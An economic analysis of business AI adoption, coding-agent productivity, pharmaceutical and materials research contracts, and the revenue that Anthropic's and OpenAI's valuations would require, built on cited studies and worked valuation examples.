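Most firms now use AI in some way. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 per cent of firms used AI. Narrower questions produce much lower figures. In August 2025, just under 10 per cent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites research finding that 11 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had deeply integrated AI into their business processes.

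Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These are small effects for a technology most of the firms were using, but the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. If AI makes someone 30 per cent more productive during those hours, it saves 27 minutes, or about 1 per cent of a 40-hour week. Few executives would notice a gain that small among everything else that affects a company's results.

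The answers are also getting old. The executives in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* responded between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of Anthropic's revenue growth.

Company records show in more detail what happens when firms adopt coding agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events from about 700 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. This method works if the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

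After adopting agents, firms produced 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more packages of code for review. But they didn't resolve significantly more of the tasks on their project lists, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase above 12 per cent. The tasks don't seem to have become longer either. More of the code needed revision, reviewers wrote more comments, and reviews took longer.

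Most of the gain from faster coding can disappear by the time a feature is finished. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time needed to finish a feature, and planning, review and testing take the rest. If programmers write code 30 per cent faster, the company can finish about 10 per cent more features. If review, which took 15 per cent of the original total time, now takes a fifth longer, the increase falls to about 7 per cent.

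The difficulty of reviewing code depends partly on how a company organises its work and partly on how capable the model is. The company could move some programmers from writing code to checking it, or write better automated tests, and a better model could make fewer mistakes. Chen and Stratton's figures can't show which solution would be cheaper, but buying more agents without either kind of improvement would mostly lengthen the queue for review.

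Anthropic's own programmers have increased their output of code eightfold. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is too optimistic, the increase in code is far larger than Chen and Stratton's average of 30 per cent. Part of the gap must come from Anthropic's skill with its own tools and its willingness to reorganise around them. But its staff also have newer models and don't pay list prices, and Chen and Stratton's average includes employees who never used an agent.

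Adoption can look more profitable than it is, because successful firms are more likely to adopt AI. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites evidence from France that AI users were mostly already more productive than other firms before they adopted it, except for firms that developed their own AI. In US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, industrial firms lost productivity when they first adopted AI, and early adopters that got through this period later grew faster. This fits the J-curve, although these firms used AI in production, often alongside robots, rather than chatbots in an office.

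OpenAI's records suggest that companies increase their use of AI after they adopt it. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that the amount of text ChatGPT generated for business customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it grew almost fourfold, so these firms accounted for about half of the total growth.

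This growth looks like customers learning to use a product they already had, but OpenAI also released GPT-5 during the same period, and newer models may write longer answers to the same question. American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research than those that didn't, so other firms may take longer to find as many uses. All five researchers work for OpenAI or did this study as paid contractors, and OpenAI benefits if buyers believe that use grows with experience.

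### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots failed

In the summer of 2025, many newspapers reported that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots had produced no return. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of about 300 AI projects that companies had announced.

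The 95 per cent is the share of all organisations studied that had not successfully put an AI tool built for a particular task into use, including those that never ran a pilot. Of all the organisations, 60 per cent had evaluated such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put a tool into use successfully, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the researchers put the success rate at 40 per cent of all organisations.

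A tool counted as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that hadn't measured the effect, or hadn't waited long enough to see one, could count as a failure even if the tool was saving money. People at conferences aren't a representative sample of businesses, and the research took place before most companies had tried coding agents.

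Even an accurate failure rate wouldn't show whether the models or the companies caused the failures. The researchers mainly blamed tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, which is close to the lack of continual learning that Patel considers a limit of the models. Others have cited the same figure as proof that companies don't know how to use AI.

### Which limit applies to which work

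The evidence points to different limits for different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What raised results |
|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | A newer model alone, in one pilot |
| Short analysis and writing | Access to any model; newer ones saved some time, but users held quality down |
| Finding uses for AI in a start-up | Learning from other firms, with the same tools |
| Delivering software in a company | More code alone wasn't enough, because review became slower |
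| Open-source programming | Unclear, because tools, habits and tasks all changed |
| General office work | Unclear, because customers gained experience while models improved |

A better model seems most likely to be enough on its own when one person controls the whole job and can easily check the result. Reorganisation matters more when several people handle the work. Coding can be either kind of work. A programmer working alone can benefit from a new agent on the day it comes out, but in a large company the same agent may produce code faster than anyone can approve it. So even in coding, where high-priced demand is strongest, some revenue will come from better models and some will come only after customers change how they work.

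Less skilled workers may benefit most from new models. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power let them work 12.3 per cent faster, with gains four times as large for the less skilled. This is encouraging for sales of cheap office licences, but less so for the idea that labs can charge experts the most, because experts may need a much better model before they notice a difference.

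Today's models still fall short on whole jobs, even when the buyers are skilled. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Epoch's staff study AI for a living, so their inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. Missing context could still explain it, but they know what a model needs to be told.

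## Research contracts in pharmaceuticals and materials

Coding already brings AI labs billions of dollars a year. Research on medicines and materials, the other high-priced use in the capability-bound thesis, has produced many announcements but little published revenue. Drug companies buy from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they seem to pay mostly for ordinary licences and usage. The multibillion-dollar contracts are with companies that specialise in designing drugs, and most of that money depends on the drugs succeeding years from now.

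### Ways to charge for research

An AI lab can sell research help like any other use of its models, or it can ask for a share of what the research produces.

| Charge | What the customer pays for | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fee | Tokens | As the customer uses the model |
| Licence | Access for a set period | At the start of the period |
| Upfront payment | The start of a joint project | On signing |
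| Milestone payment | An agreed step, such as treating the first patient | Over several years, if at all |
| Royalty | A percentage of the drug's sales | After approval |
| Share of intellectual property | Part ownership of a patent | When the owners sell or license the drug |

With a usage fee or a licence, the drug company pays even if the research fails, and it owes nothing more if the drug earns billions. A royalty moves both the risk and the possible gain to the AI lab.

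OpenAI has shown interest in taking more of that risk. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), predicted that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created" as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery. At a panel in Davos, she suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovers with its technology, according to The Information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in February that the company could cover a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty. OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

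OpenAI has since tried outcome-based pricing on simpler work. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request. OpenAI and the customer know within minutes or days whether a support request has been resolved, but they may need more than a decade to learn whether a drug works. By then, they could disagree about how much the model contributed.

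Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, rejected the idea the day after Altman raised it. Competition is an obvious obstacle, because a drug company can refuse to pay a royalty if another lab will sell it a similar model by the token. Patent law could also reduce what a royalty brings in. US law recognises only humans as inventors, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A contract can still require a royalty whoever the inventor is. But if AI did so much of the work that no person counted as the inventor, the company might not get the patent that lets it charge a high price, and a royalty on its sales would then bring in little.

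### From a target to an approved drug

Drug research usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity a drug should change. Researchers design a compound that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials test its safety in a small group of people, phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

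OpenAI estimates that going from target discovery to US approval takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average. Fewer than a tenth of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026). The invented example below is consistent with both figures. Its costs exclude interest on money spent years before a drug earns anything.

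| Stage | Years | Cost per project | Chance of success | Projects started per approved drug | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and design | 3 | $20 million | 75% | 24.7 | $494 million |
| Cell and animal tests | 1 | $10 million | 67% | 18.5 | $185 million |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $20 million | 50% | 12.3 | $247 million |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $50 million | 30% | 6.2 | $309 million |
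| Phase 3 | 3 | $200 million | 60% | 1.9 | $370 million |
| Review | 1 | $5 million | 90% | 1.1 | $6 million |
| Whole path | 12 | | 4% | | $1.61 billion |

A successful project costs $305 million from start to finish, and failed projects account for the other $1.3 billion. A model that helps a company avoid failures can therefore be worth more than one that helps it work faster.

| Improvement | Years to approval | Cost per approved drug |
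|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $1.61 billion |
| Target and design take half the time and money | 10.5 | $1.36 billion |
| Phase 2 success rises from 30% to 45% | 12 | $1.20 billion |

AI labs have made most of their visible progress in design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, as well as leading human experts can. But a compound can attach to its target and still do nothing for patients if the target matters little in the disease. To raise the success rate in phase 2, a model would have to predict what happens in a human body, which is much harder than designing a molecule that fits.

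MedCity News reports that Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS), a large American drug company, already uses AI to screen all of its small-molecule candidates (the kind of compound in most pills) before any laboratory work. BMS aims to cut its development times by 30 per cent. In the example, that would save 3.6 years, almost as long as the whole period before human trials, so BMS could hardly reach its target through faster design alone. Its chief executive, Chris Boerner, warned the industry against promising that AI will cure cancer "in our lifetime".

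AI can remove some of the office work that surrounds a trial. Udinmwen (2026) describes one example in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. If document review delayed a twelve-year project by six months in total, an 89 per cent cut would bring approval forward by a little over five months. In October, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose agents monitor studies and warn of delays (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*).

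Better software can't remove the other delays as easily. Hospitals have to find suitable patients, and researchers testing whether a treatment slows a disease over two years have to follow patients for that long. Laboratory capacity also limits the gain from faster design. A model may generate ten times as many compounds, but technicians or robots still have to make and test them.

Rentosertib is one of the few AI-designed drugs that have produced results in patients. Insilico Medicine developed it with its own specialised models to treat a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. In a phase 2a trial that the company published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Even after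 a successful phase 2, a drug in the example has only a 54 per cent chance of approval.

Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet subsidiary that designs drugs with AI, is at an earlier stage. It reported positive preclinical results in November 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It had hoped to start its first human trials by the end of 2025 but later moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). Even if it succeeds, most of its sales royalties are likely to be years away.

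### Cash and headline sums

A drug company may pay only a small part of a research contract's headline value up front. Eli Lilly agreed in January 2024 to pay Isomorphic Labs $45 million up front and up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, according to Fortune (2024). Lilly would also pay royalties of up to a low double-digit percentage of net sales. Isomorphic Labs (2024) valued this deal and a similar one with Novartis at nearly $3 billion together, before royalties.

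| Customer | Cash up front | Maximum milestones | Up-front share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | $45 million | $1.7 billion | 2.6% |
| Novartis | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | 3.0% |

Headlines about other deals also give the maximum value. Lilly expanded its work with Insilico in a deal worth up to $2.75 billion, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* puts AstraZeneca's partnership with the drug-discovery company insitro at $1.5 billion. In *Novo Nordisk and OpenAI forge alliance to drive speedy drug development*, Kartal Allen (2026) cites figures from the research firm GlobalData showing that the total value of AI partnerships rose by 120 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If that total counts maximum payments, the cash actually paid may have grown much more slowly.

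Suppose an AI company signs a contract worth up to $300 million for one drug, just as design begins. Suppose also that half of approved drugs reach the sales target and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. The chances and times are the same as in the earlier example.

| Event | Payment | Chance | Years until payment | Value at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial | $10 million | 50% | 4 | $3.4 million |
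| Start of phase 3 | $20 million | 7.5% | 8 | $0.7 million |
| Approval | $70 million | 4% | 12 | $0.9 million |
| Sales target | $200 million | 2% | 15 | $1.0 million |
| Total | $300 million | | | $6.0 million |

The contract is worth 2 per cent of its headline value, and a royalty can be worth an even smaller share. If the drug would sell for $1 billion a year for ten years, a 5 per cent royalty could bring in $500 million, but it is worth only about $4 million at signing. An AI lab that provided $5 million of computing in exchange for that royalty would expect to lose money.

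A lab could earn more with a more capable model. If the model raised the phase 2 success rate to 45 per cent, the royalty would be worth almost $6 million, and the lab would make a small profit. It could also take a share in many projects, so that it depended less on any one of them succeeding. But it would still have to pay for computing now and wait more than a decade for most of the sales.

For now, Isomorphic gets much more money from investors than from these upfront payments. It raised $5 billion in November, about 60 times the combined upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis. Two days later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a collaboration with MSD, known in the United States as Merck. AiSeek reports that MSD will contribute research data and make an upfront payment, milestone payments and royalty payments.

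### What drug companies buy from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed broader agreements that look more like ordinary business software contracts. BMS is giving Claude to more than 30,000 employees for research, manufacturing and commercial work, according to Fierce Pharma's *BMS taps Anthropic's Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption to speed R&D*. At Anthropic's list price of $20 a month per licence, 30,000 licences would cost $7.2 million a year, plus token charges. If BMS spent an average of $200 a month per employee, Anthropic would earn $72 million a year. That is more than Lilly paid Isomorphic up front, and BMS would pay it every year whether or not any drug succeeded.

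Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of obesity drugs, agreed in April to use OpenAI's models from drug discovery to commercial operations and to train its staff to use AI, according to Novo Nordisk (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) reports that the company disclosed no financial terms. Five months later, it signed up for Claude Science, Anthropic's research platform, as *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports. A customer that works with both labs can compare their prices and has little reason to promise either a share of its drugs.

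Much of this revenue could arrive without better models. BioSpace reports that large drug companies are using AI more, but that drug discovery "is not the primary success story—yet". If these companies mainly use AI to write reports and find documents, they are buying the same kind of product as a bank or an insurer. Their spending then depends on how well their staff learn to use it, even though the press releases emphasise new medicines.

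Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for roughly $400 million in April, Mills reports. In its prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, the company wrote that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described research partnerships with six organisations, including BMS, and its own drug programmes. The company added that it would need to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine. This supports the view that model capability limits the use of AI in drug discovery, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting better models.

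If Anthropic developed drugs itself, it could keep the whole profit from a success instead of a small royalty, but it would also have to pay for the failures or find a partner that will. It could also lose customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drug companies may see Anthropic as a competitor, though its executives have said it may concentrate on neglected diseases. Drug companies that fear competition can switch to another AI lab or use their own AI tools.

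### Materials

AI could shorten a larger part of the work in materials research than in drug research, because materials researchers don't have to wait for clinical trials and can quickly feed each measurement back to the model. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, two American start-ups, combine AI with automated laboratories for this reason. CuspAI, a British company, uses AI to propose materials with the properties a customer specifies.

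When Periodic Labs announced itself in 2025, it said it was helping a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips had trouble getting rid of heat. It was training custom agents to help the manufacturer's engineers interpret their experiments. An AI company can charge for such work before anyone discovers a new material.

Manufacturing a new material at scale is often harder than making the first sample. A material that works when made by the gram may crack, cost too much or contain impurities when a factory makes it by the tonne. A battery maker may also want to charge and discharge a new cell for months before using it in a car. A better AI model could suggest fewer bad candidates and help fix the manufacturing process, but a company would still have to build the factory.

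If a new material reached the market five years after signing instead of twelve, the same royalty would be worth almost twice as much at a discount rate of 10 per cent. But the material might bring in less revenue than a drug, because a manufacturer can often choose a slightly heavier or less durable material at a lower price, while a patient may have only one effective drug. An AI company that designs materials could therefore earn less than one that designs drugs, even if it is paid sooner.

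### How much revenue research could provide

Research budgets roughly cap what AI labs can earn from companies that pay for AI out of those budgets. MedCity News puts the drug industry's research spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The table uses assumed figures of $300 billion for drug research and $100 billion for materials research. The materials figure is especially uncertain because chemical companies, battery makers and chipmakers all do materials research as part of larger programmes.

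| Research budget | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, $300 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| Materials, $100 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Both | $20 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Even at 20 per cent, the two fields together would bring the whole AI industry only slightly more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At 5 per cent, they would bring in less than a third of Anthropic's figure.

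In the drug example, target selection and design account for 31 per cent of the cost of an approved drug. To earn 20 per cent of the budget from this work alone, AI suppliers would need to take about two thirds of what drug companies now spend on it. They would have a better case if they raised the phase 2 success rate to 45 per cent, which would save 26 per cent of the cost per drug. But for suppliers to earn the same 20 per cent, drug companies would have to pay them more than three quarters of the saving.

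These budgets could grow if each approved drug cost less to develop, because companies might start projects that they now consider too risky. Research budgets don't limit royalties, which come out of sales. If AI-designed drugs sold for $500 billion a year, which would take many years, a 5 per cent royalty would bring in $25 billion a year. Under present contracts, specialist designers such as Isomorphic and Insilico are more likely to collect it than a lab that sells general models by the token.

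### Erdil and Barnett's case against research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people in the AI industry expect too much from research, and that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

They start with past growth in US output per hour of work, which averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research added about as much, so research contributed roughly a fifth of the growth in total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning by doing.

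Erdil and Barnett reach a similar result when they compare total spending. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research and $5 trillion on capital, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, around five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. In a $30 trillion economy, 10 per cent more labour would add about $1.8 trillion a year, while 10 per cent more research would eventually add about $360 billion.

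Researchers' jobs are also hard to automate completely. Erdil and Barnett list 14 tasks of medical scientists and judge that a model could do only six of them, including just one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone. The tasks that require more than that include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They expect that an AI able to do the whole job could already do most other jobs, so employers would have automated much ordinary work by then.

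Erdil and Barnett's estimate of past growth may understate the importance of research. Companies often buy new equipment because researchers have improved it, but growth accounting attributes much of the benefit to the spending. Companies would probably have spent less on computers, for example, if nobody had invented better ones. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, a 1 per cent increase in research would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, half as much as the same increase in labour.

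Their figures are also consistent with research being very valuable per dollar. If labour in general has five times the effect of research but costs 20 times as much, a dollar of research labour adds about four times as much output as a dollar of ordinary labour. This comparison overstates the advantage because research also needs equipment and materials. Still, it suggests that society could gain a lot from AI researchers even if ordinary work remains the larger market.

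AI labs would collect only part of that gain. When one company invents a better battery, rivals learn from it, and buyers benefit from cheaper cars. The inventor won't pay an AI lab for benefits that go to other people. A cure for a rare disease could likewise be worth far more to patients than anyone can afford to pay. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about revenue than as a judgement of what AI is good for.

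### Whether AI research is different

Research on AI itself is the most important possible exception, because a lab can use the results to build better AI researchers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that labs will concentrate on this work because its benefits compound. It also predicts that, for a year or two, public models will have many unused abilities outside AI research, because the most talented people will be working on automation at the labs. Labs could then make rapid progress while a lack of deployment holds back ordinary demand.

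Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI research can run away by itself, because it needs experiments as well as ideas. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, each new one adds less. They cite an estimate for American manufacturing in which labour and capital have an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which means that neither can easily replace the other. With equal weight on research labour *L* and computing *C*, and both starting at 1, progress *P* would be

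*P = (½L⁻⁰·⁴³ + ½C⁻⁰·⁴³)⁻²·³³*

Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's research makes it easier to substitute researchers and computing for each other than the other formula does. The two formulas give very different results when a lab has more AI researchers but the same amount of computing.

| Research labour multiplied by | Progress, manufacturing estimate | Progress, Tadepalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
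| 10 | 2.4 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast |
| 100 | 3.7 times as fast | 12.6 times as fast |
| Without limit | At most 5 times as fast | No limit |

Nobody knows which estimate is closer for AI research. METR's staff found that research at Anthropic had accelerated to about twice its earlier pace, which is consistent with either estimate. The finding shows that AI can speed up research before it can do every part of a researcher's job, which weakens the idea that research can't be valuably automated until almost everything else has been.

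However, a lab doesn't earn revenue by using AI for its own research. It has to sell the improved models, and most of the buyers could still be programmers and office workers. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about where a lab's sales come from even if AI research is the most valuable thing it does with its models.

AI's results in 2026 give their view mixed support. AI solved long-standing problems in mathematics before it could reliably replace an ordinary employee, nearly the opposite of the order they expected. But mathematics depends on abstract reasoning, the part of research they thought easiest to automate, and few companies spend much on proofs.

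Biology has more potential buyers, but experiments still take time. OpenAI has publicised an analysis of millions of mouse brain cells that took 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America. That speed saves researchers a lot of work, but only after they have collected the data. In September, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system similar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but Mills reports that some scientists considered the claims overblown. A drug company would need to turn a finding like that into a treatment before earning anything from patients.

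## What revenue the valuations require

Research on drugs and materials might bring the whole AI industry $20 billion to $80 billion a year. Whether that is a lot depends on how much revenue a lab needs to justify its share price, which an investor can estimate by working backwards from that price.

### From a share price to a revenue target

Suppose an investor buys shares in a company worth $1.4 trillion, which was Anthropic's fully diluted value at the top of its first price range. The investor wants a return of 12 per cent a year, and the company pays no dividend, so the return must come entirely from a higher share price. After five years the company must be worth 1.76 times as much, or about $2.47 trillion. If shareholders then pay 25 times earnings, the company needs a profit of about $99 billion a year. At a net margin of 25 per cent (the share of revenue left after all costs and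 tax), that requires revenue of about $395 billion a year.

With *V* for today's value, *r* for the required return, *t* for the number of years, *k* for the earnings multiple and *m* for the net margin, the required revenue is

*R = V(1 + r)ᵗ / (k × m)*

The required revenue is nearly six times Anthropic's third-quarter run rate of $68 billion. To reach it in five years, revenue would have to grow by 42 per cent a year. Few companies of that size have ever sustained that rate, though Anthropic grew by 47 per cent in its last reported quarter.

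The margin and the multiple matter as much as the price does.

| Net margin | 15 times earnings | 25 times earnings | 35 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,097 billion | $658 billion | $470 billion |
| 25% | $658 billion | $395 billion | $282 billion |
| 35% | $470 billion | $282 billion | $201 billion |

A margin of 25 per cent is far above what Anthropic has achieved so far. Mowshowitz puts its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11 per cent. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, and Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. The trend is more encouraging, as computing costs fell from more than 250 per cent of quarterly revenue to 48 per cent, according to Damodaran's *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026).

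A multiple of 25 means investors in 2031 will still expect fast growth. Steady, the invented company whose profit grows by 3 per cent a year, was worth 14 times earnings. At that multiple, required revenue rises to $705 billion.

The calculation leaves out future dilution, the fall in each shareholder's stake when a company issues new shares. Even the fully diluted share count excludes shares that Anthropic will later give its staff or sell to investors. If the number of shares grew by 3 per cent a year, the company would need $458 billion of revenue instead of $395 billion.

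The calculation also ignores Anthropic's cash, which would reduce the revenue it needs. FutureSearch's *What will Anthropic's public-market capitalization be 90 days after its IPO* puts that cash at $213 billion after the share sale. If Anthropic could leave the money untouched and earn 12 per cent on it, the rest of the business would need only $335 billion of revenue, but Anthropic raised the money to spend on computing.

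If the company takes ten years to reach its target instead of five, it needs $696 billion of revenue, because the investor has to earn 12 per cent a year for another five years. The growth rate it needs falls to 26 per cent a year, so the price can still be justified if adoption is slow, but the market has to end up much larger.

The revenue required also rises and falls with the share price. On the same assumptions, when Anthropic's shares rebounded from $73.85 to $106.45 in late November, the revenue needed in five years rose from about $376 billion to $541 billion.

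### Who could spend $395 billion

To give a sense of how large $395 billion is, this table shows how many buyers one lab would need at today's prices if all its revenue came from a single source.

| Source | Price per year | Buyers needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $190 | 2.1 billion people | Nearly 100 million pay for ChatGPT |
| Office licences | $240 | 1.6 billion employees | Deloitte has made Claude available to 470,000 |
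| Coding agents, light use | $2,400 | 165 million programmers | The earlier example assumed 20 million |
| Coding agents, heavy use | $12,000 | 33 million programmers | The earlier example assumed 20 million |

Research contracts alone can't supply the $395 billion either, since that is almost all of the $400 billion that drug and materials companies were assumed to spend on research.

So a lab would need to combine several sources of revenue. The next table compares four combinations, in billions of dollars a year. Light and heavy coding both assume 20 million programmers, and research revenue is either 5 or 20 per cent of the research budgets.

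| | Subscriptions | Office work | Coding agents | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide use at today's prices | 95 | 120 | 48 | 20 | 283 |
| High-priced uses only | 0 | 0 | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| High-priced uses and a moderate mass market | 34 | 48 | 240 | 80 | 402 |
| Office workers become heavy users | 34 | 300 | 48 | 20 | 402 |

Even with 500 million subscribers, five times as many as ChatGPT has, and 500 million office licences, the lab would be more than $100 billion short of the revenue its valuation requires. Cheap plans alone would therefore not justify the valuation. The lab would have to raise its prices or sell a lot of advertising as well.

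High-priced uses come closer, and would reach $395 billion without any mass market if employers paid about $1,300 a month per programmer instead of $1,000. The strict version of the capability-bound thesis, in which a few valuable uses justify the whole valuation, is therefore possible in principle. But it requires nearly every programmer in the example to be a heavy user, and research contracts at the top of a range that no lab has come near.

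In the last combination, employers spend an average of $1,500 a year on AI for each of 200 million office workers. That is more than the $240 for a basic licence but less than the $2,400 it might cost for an employee to hand whole reports to an agent. Spending could reach this level because staff learn to use current agents, or because better agents make more of their work worth handing over. Erdil and Barnett expect this kind of ordinary work to matter most, and revenue from it would make the valuation less dependent on coding.

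All four combinations assume that a single lab has the whole market, which it won't. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). On the same assumptions, OpenAI needs $352 billion of revenue in five years, so the two labs together need $747 billion. The largest numbers in each column of the table add up to only $715 billion. If employers paid $2,000 a month for each programmer, the top of the range that AI Tool Briefing gives for engineers at large customers, the total would be $955 billion. That would cover both labs and leave about $208 billion for Google and the makers of open-weight models.

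Other uses, such as customer service and accounting, could supply some of the revenue. The $747 billion that the two labs need is also only about 1.5 per cent of the world's yearly wages, which Patel puts at $50 trillion. Anthropic has encouraged investors to think in these terms. It puts its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn if it captured every possible sale, at $30 trillion, which Fortune (2026) compares to the entire output of the US economy. A lab needs just over 1 per cent of such a market to reach $395 billion. But any revenue target looks easy as a percentage of a large enough market, and an investor can't tell from the percentage who will pay.

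### The published forecasts

In August 2026, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, estimated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify the $2 trillion valuation it was then rumoured to be seeking. In his slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he assumed a cost of capital of 10 per cent and an after-tax operating margin of 30 per cent. He concluded that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the market took ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen.

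He then did the same for all companies selling AI products and services, using a combined valuation of $5 trillion, which he considered conservative. He assumed a lower margin of 20 per cent. These companies would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years, a tenth of the wages in Patel's estimate.

After Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). That is almost exactly its fully diluted value at the offer price. He expects revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, with an operating margin of 27.5 per cent and a cost of capital of 9.74 per cent. His revenue forecasts range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. If value fell in proportion to revenue, the worst case would make Anthropic worth about $300 billion, and investors who bought at the offer price would lose about four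 fifths of their money.

Damodaran also assumes that each dollar Anthropic invests adds three dollars of yearly revenue. Increasing yearly revenue from $68 billion to $1 trillion would then take only about $310 billion in investment. That figure can hold if Anthropic keeps renting most of its computing from other companies, because rent counts as a running cost, not investment. The rent then has to fit within the 72.5 per cent of revenue that his margin leaves for costs.

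Goldman Sachs is more optimistic about the next few years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* that the bank's analysts expect revenue of about $685 billion in 2030, with $586 billion from business customers and about $100 billion from everyone else. They also expect Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing by then and to have no positive free cash flow until 2030.

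If Goldman is right, Anthropic will pass the $395 billion target early, but its profit is less certain. Computing would take 58 per cent of revenue, compared with the 48 per cent that Damodaran reports. To earn a net margin of 25 per cent at a tax rate of 21 per cent, Anthropic would have to keep salaries, marketing and all other costs to a tenth of revenue. At the earlier multiple and required return, revenue of $685 billion in four years would make Anthropic worth $2.7 trillion today with a 25 per cent margin, but only $1.1 trillion with a 10 per cent margin.

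Goldman also had a reason to be optimistic. It helped lead Anthropic's share sale, and the prospectus cover lists it first among the banks. Banks that lead a share sale earn a fee on the shares they sell and want their clients to buy. The forecast may still be right, but it isn't independent support for the price.

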